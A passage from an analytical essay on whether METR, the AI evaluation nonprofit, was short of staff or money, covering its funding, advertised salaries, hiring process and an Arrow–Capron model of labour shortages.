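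METR's funding grew a great deal. In October 2024, it announced about $17 million in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The Audacious Project is a joint fund for large charitable projects. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still looking for donors and thought each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. On 14 August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Most of those months fell before the interview, so Barnes probably knew about much of the money by then.

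METR could certainly have afforded more people at the salaries it was advertising. Paying all 35 of its staff the top advertised salary would cost about $17.6 million a year. The $71 million would cover that for four years, or twice as many people for two, although METR also has to pay for offices, equipment and contractors, and donors may spread their commitments over a longer period.

### Whom METR lacked

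Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR struggled to hire "enough researchers". But the $503,000 in the press accounts is the top of the pay range for METR's merged technical post, which was mainly for the group that runs its evaluations. Most of that group's work is research engineering. METR wanted people who could write both quick prototypes and systems that others could maintain, and who could lead a large project from idea to delivery. By early August it was advertising for this group by name, at the same pay, in *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*.

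METR was short of other staff too. Neev Parikh, one of its researchers, told Business Insider that the shortage limited how many questions the team could study, especially about how AI systems reason internally. He said he would be very happy to see ten times as many people in the field. Such studies need people to design them as well as people to run them. METR also wanted a cloud infrastructure engineer with at least eight years' experience. By late August it was looking for cyberforensics staff as well, as it began to investigate incidents inside labs.

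METR's case therefore supports a wider claim than the one Andy Jones made for Anthropic in 2021. METR was short of several kinds of technical staff, and its best-paid advertised post called for engineering much more than research science. Barnes compared the value of people with that of money, not engineers with scientists, and METR's 2024 appeal had also grouped engineers and scientists together.

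### Arrow and Capron's test

In the 1950s, American employers complained that they could not find enough engineers and scientists. *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, explained how such a shortage could arise. When demand grows, employers take time to raise pay and workers take time to respond, and in the meantime employers want more people at the going salary than they can find. Higher pay gradually fills some posts, but new demand creates others, so the shortage can last as long as demand keeps growing.

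An invented field shows how this works. Each year its employers want 12 more engineers than the year before at any given salary. Every rise of $10,000 closes three vacancies, because some engineers enter the field and some employers give up looking. The employers raise pay by $1,000 a year for each vacancy in the field. The number of vacancies then settles at

12 ÷ (0.0003 × 1,000) = 40,

where 0.0003 is the number of vacancies that each extra dollar closes. With 40 vacancies, pay rises by $40,000 a year and closes 12 of them, but demand adds another 12. The field stays 40 engineers short even though pay rises every year. If demand grew twice as fast, the shortage would settle at 80. If employers raised pay twice as readily, it would settle at 20.

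By this test, METR faced a shortage if demand for the kind of worker it needed was growing, pay was rising but not fast enough, and its posts stayed open at the going salary.

Demand was growing. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing how well Anthropic monitored its own AI agents. METR's investigation at Anthropic, published in November, took its researchers a combined 44 weeks. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and nearly the same access as its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those six were about a sixth of METR's staff of 35.

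Other evaluators were also taking on more work, and they recruit many of the same people. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations to assess its models from inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team of six will work there for four months, about 100 person-weeks in total. In May, Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* had reproduced a statement, apparently by Barnes, that described METR and similar groups as "woefully under-resourced". METR was then struggling to carry out all the evaluations that companies and governments wanted.

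It is harder to tell how long METR's posts stayed open, because METR could hire several people through one advertisement and leave it up for more. METR published the merged post on 10 March, and Jobera, a job board, still listed it on 12 June. The advertisement for the evaluation group was online on 5 August, almost five months after METR published the merged post. In April, the Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* described METR as a 30-person organisation, so METR seems to have added about five people by the time of the interview. At that rate it would take nearly two years to double.

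The infrastructure job is easier to interpret because METR wanted only one such engineer. METR advertised it on 24 March, and it was still open 11 weeks later, which is not unusually long. In TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*, the head of engineering at one technology company says that AI jobs which once took two to three months to fill now take four to six months or more. He counts AI safety researchers among the people large companies recruit most aggressively. METR's vacancies are consistent with a shortage across the AI industry. They would suggest a worse shortage in safety work only if they had stayed open much longer than other employers' vacancies.

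### METR's pay and a lab's

The table compares METR's 2026 salaries with the ranges in three earlier METR advertisements: one for research engineers, another from May 2024, and a joint one for engineers and scientists.

| Post | When online | Advertised salary | Midpoint | Rise in midpoint by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer or scientist | By April 2025 | $158,000–$276,000 | $217,000 | 82% |
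| Research engineer | By May 2024 | $180,000–$420,000 | $300,000 | 31% |
| Another technical post | May 2024 | $209,000–$555,000 | $382,000 | 3% |
| Merged technical post | March 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | $394,000 | |

METR's pay rose by 3%, 31% or 82%, depending on which earlier advertisement is used for comparison. The minimum salary rose by at least a third in every comparison. The maximum fell compared with the third advertisement, although METR said in 2026 that it might pay exceptional researchers much more than the stated maximum. Either METR had to offer more to attract the same kind of people, or it was looking for more experienced ones.

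A recruiter told TechTarget that AI and machine-learning salaries had risen by 35–45% in two years, and that senior jobs now paid $300,000 to $650,000. METR's pay had almost kept up with the market since its advertisement for research engineers. It had once compared its pay with Bay Area technology jobs, but by November 2026 it was aiming higher, promising base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

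Base salary leaves out the shares that labs give their staff. METR's president, Chris Painter, acknowledged to Business Insider that METR's pay was close to the labs' but came without equity. For example, an engineer who chose $450,000 a year at METR over the same salary plus $400,000 a year in shares at a lab would give up almost half of the lab's total pay, as well as any later rise in the value of the shares.

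METR could try to match the lab by offering 15 new people $850,000 each, but it could hardly keep paying its 35 existing staff $450,000 for similar work. Paying all 50 people $850,000 would raise its annual salary bill from about $16 million to $42.5 million. Each new hire would add almost $1.8 million a year, including the raises for existing staff, and the $71 million would last about 20 months. At $450,000 each, it would last more than three years.

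These figures are invented, except for METR's staff and funding, but they make Barnes's claim that METR lacked people, not money, look too simple. METR had enough money to hire many people at the salaries it offered, but perhaps not enough to outbid the labs for long. In Arrow and Capron's terms, some of its posts may have stayed open because the market rate for such engineers, including shares, was higher than METR's offer.

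### Other reasons for an open post

METR also has high hiring standards. Its hiring process can include a coding test, take-home work, technical interviews, an interview about how the candidate works with others, and about two days of paid work at the office. An organisation of 35 people has good reason to be careful when senior staff have little time to supervise newcomers, the problem employers described to MATS in late 2025. But someone METR turns down might be good enough for another employer, so a post may stay open after a long search because the employer is choosy.

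METR's location requirements had become stricter. The joint advertisement had offered hybrid or remote work, with Berkeley preferred. By 2026 technical staff were in the Berkeley office three to five days a week, and METR asked applicants to say if this would be a problem. Meanwhile, according to TechTarget, large technology companies were using flexible remote work to attract people. The stricter rule may suit METR's new work, since someone investigating an incident inside a lab may need to be on site, but it rules out good engineers who can't move. If METR had been desperate for engineers of any kind, it would probably have kept the remote option. It does have one advantage in recruiting from abroad, because as a non-profit it can usually sponsor a skilled-worker visa without entering the American visa lottery.

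Some engineers would choose a lab even at the same pay, because they could work with its newest models and see their research change a product. METR can now offer more of that access, since the six researchers at Anthropic can use internal tools much like those Anthropic's own risk teams use. METR's advantage over a lab job is independence, and Painter thought more lab employees might be willing to join if governments set clear rules for outside evaluation. A law requiring safety audits would give evaluators a more secure future and perhaps more influence over what companies do.

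Slow hiring probably also kept some posts open for longer. *Technical Recruiter* shows that METR began looking for its first dedicated recruiter only in late 2024. The recruiter would handle hiring for research, engineering, policy and operations, and METR would consider someone part-time. Until then, other staff presumably did the recruiting alongside their own jobs. METR may have had more help by the summer of 2026, but it still needed people to mark take-home tests and run technical interviews, and these were probably the same people whom companies and governments wanted for evaluations.

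METR has made at least one part of its hiring process easier for people who already have jobs. Its general application form, from January 2023, describes an ideal trial period of one to four weeks, but METR now asks for two days. A lab engineer could manage that, but could seldom take four weeks off to try another job.

### Where more evaluators could come from

Painter thought the field could grow very quickly once the industry agreed on standards or governments set rules. That would require many suitable people to exist already, and he mentioned lab employees as likely recruits. If they do exist, METR is short of capable people who will accept its pay and conditions, and it could hire them without waiting for anyone to be trained. Barnes and Parikh were more worried that the whole field had too few people. Both problems could exist at once, but better pay or clearer rules would help METR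 much sooner with a shortage of willing people than with a shortage of capable ones.

Hiring from labs makes most sense when the scarce skill is specialised. Someone who has trained frontier models knows where a company might misread its own results, and which records to ask for after an incident. For its merged post, METR wanted people who knew how frontier research projects succeed and fail, which calls for that kind of background. A bank's software engineer would take a long time to learn this outside a lab.

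Other jobs can go to people with more ordinary experience. METR required its infrastructure engineer to know cloud systems well, but considered familiarity with AI safety only a bonus. Many software companies employ people who could do this job. The labs have also moved engineers from other teams into part of their safety work. Engineers who can make such a move have widely useful skills, and are scarce mainly because other teams want them too.

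When METR hires a researcher from a lab's safety team, the field remains just as short of people, because the researcher was already working on AI safety. But the researcher can say more in public afterwards. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports about it and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.
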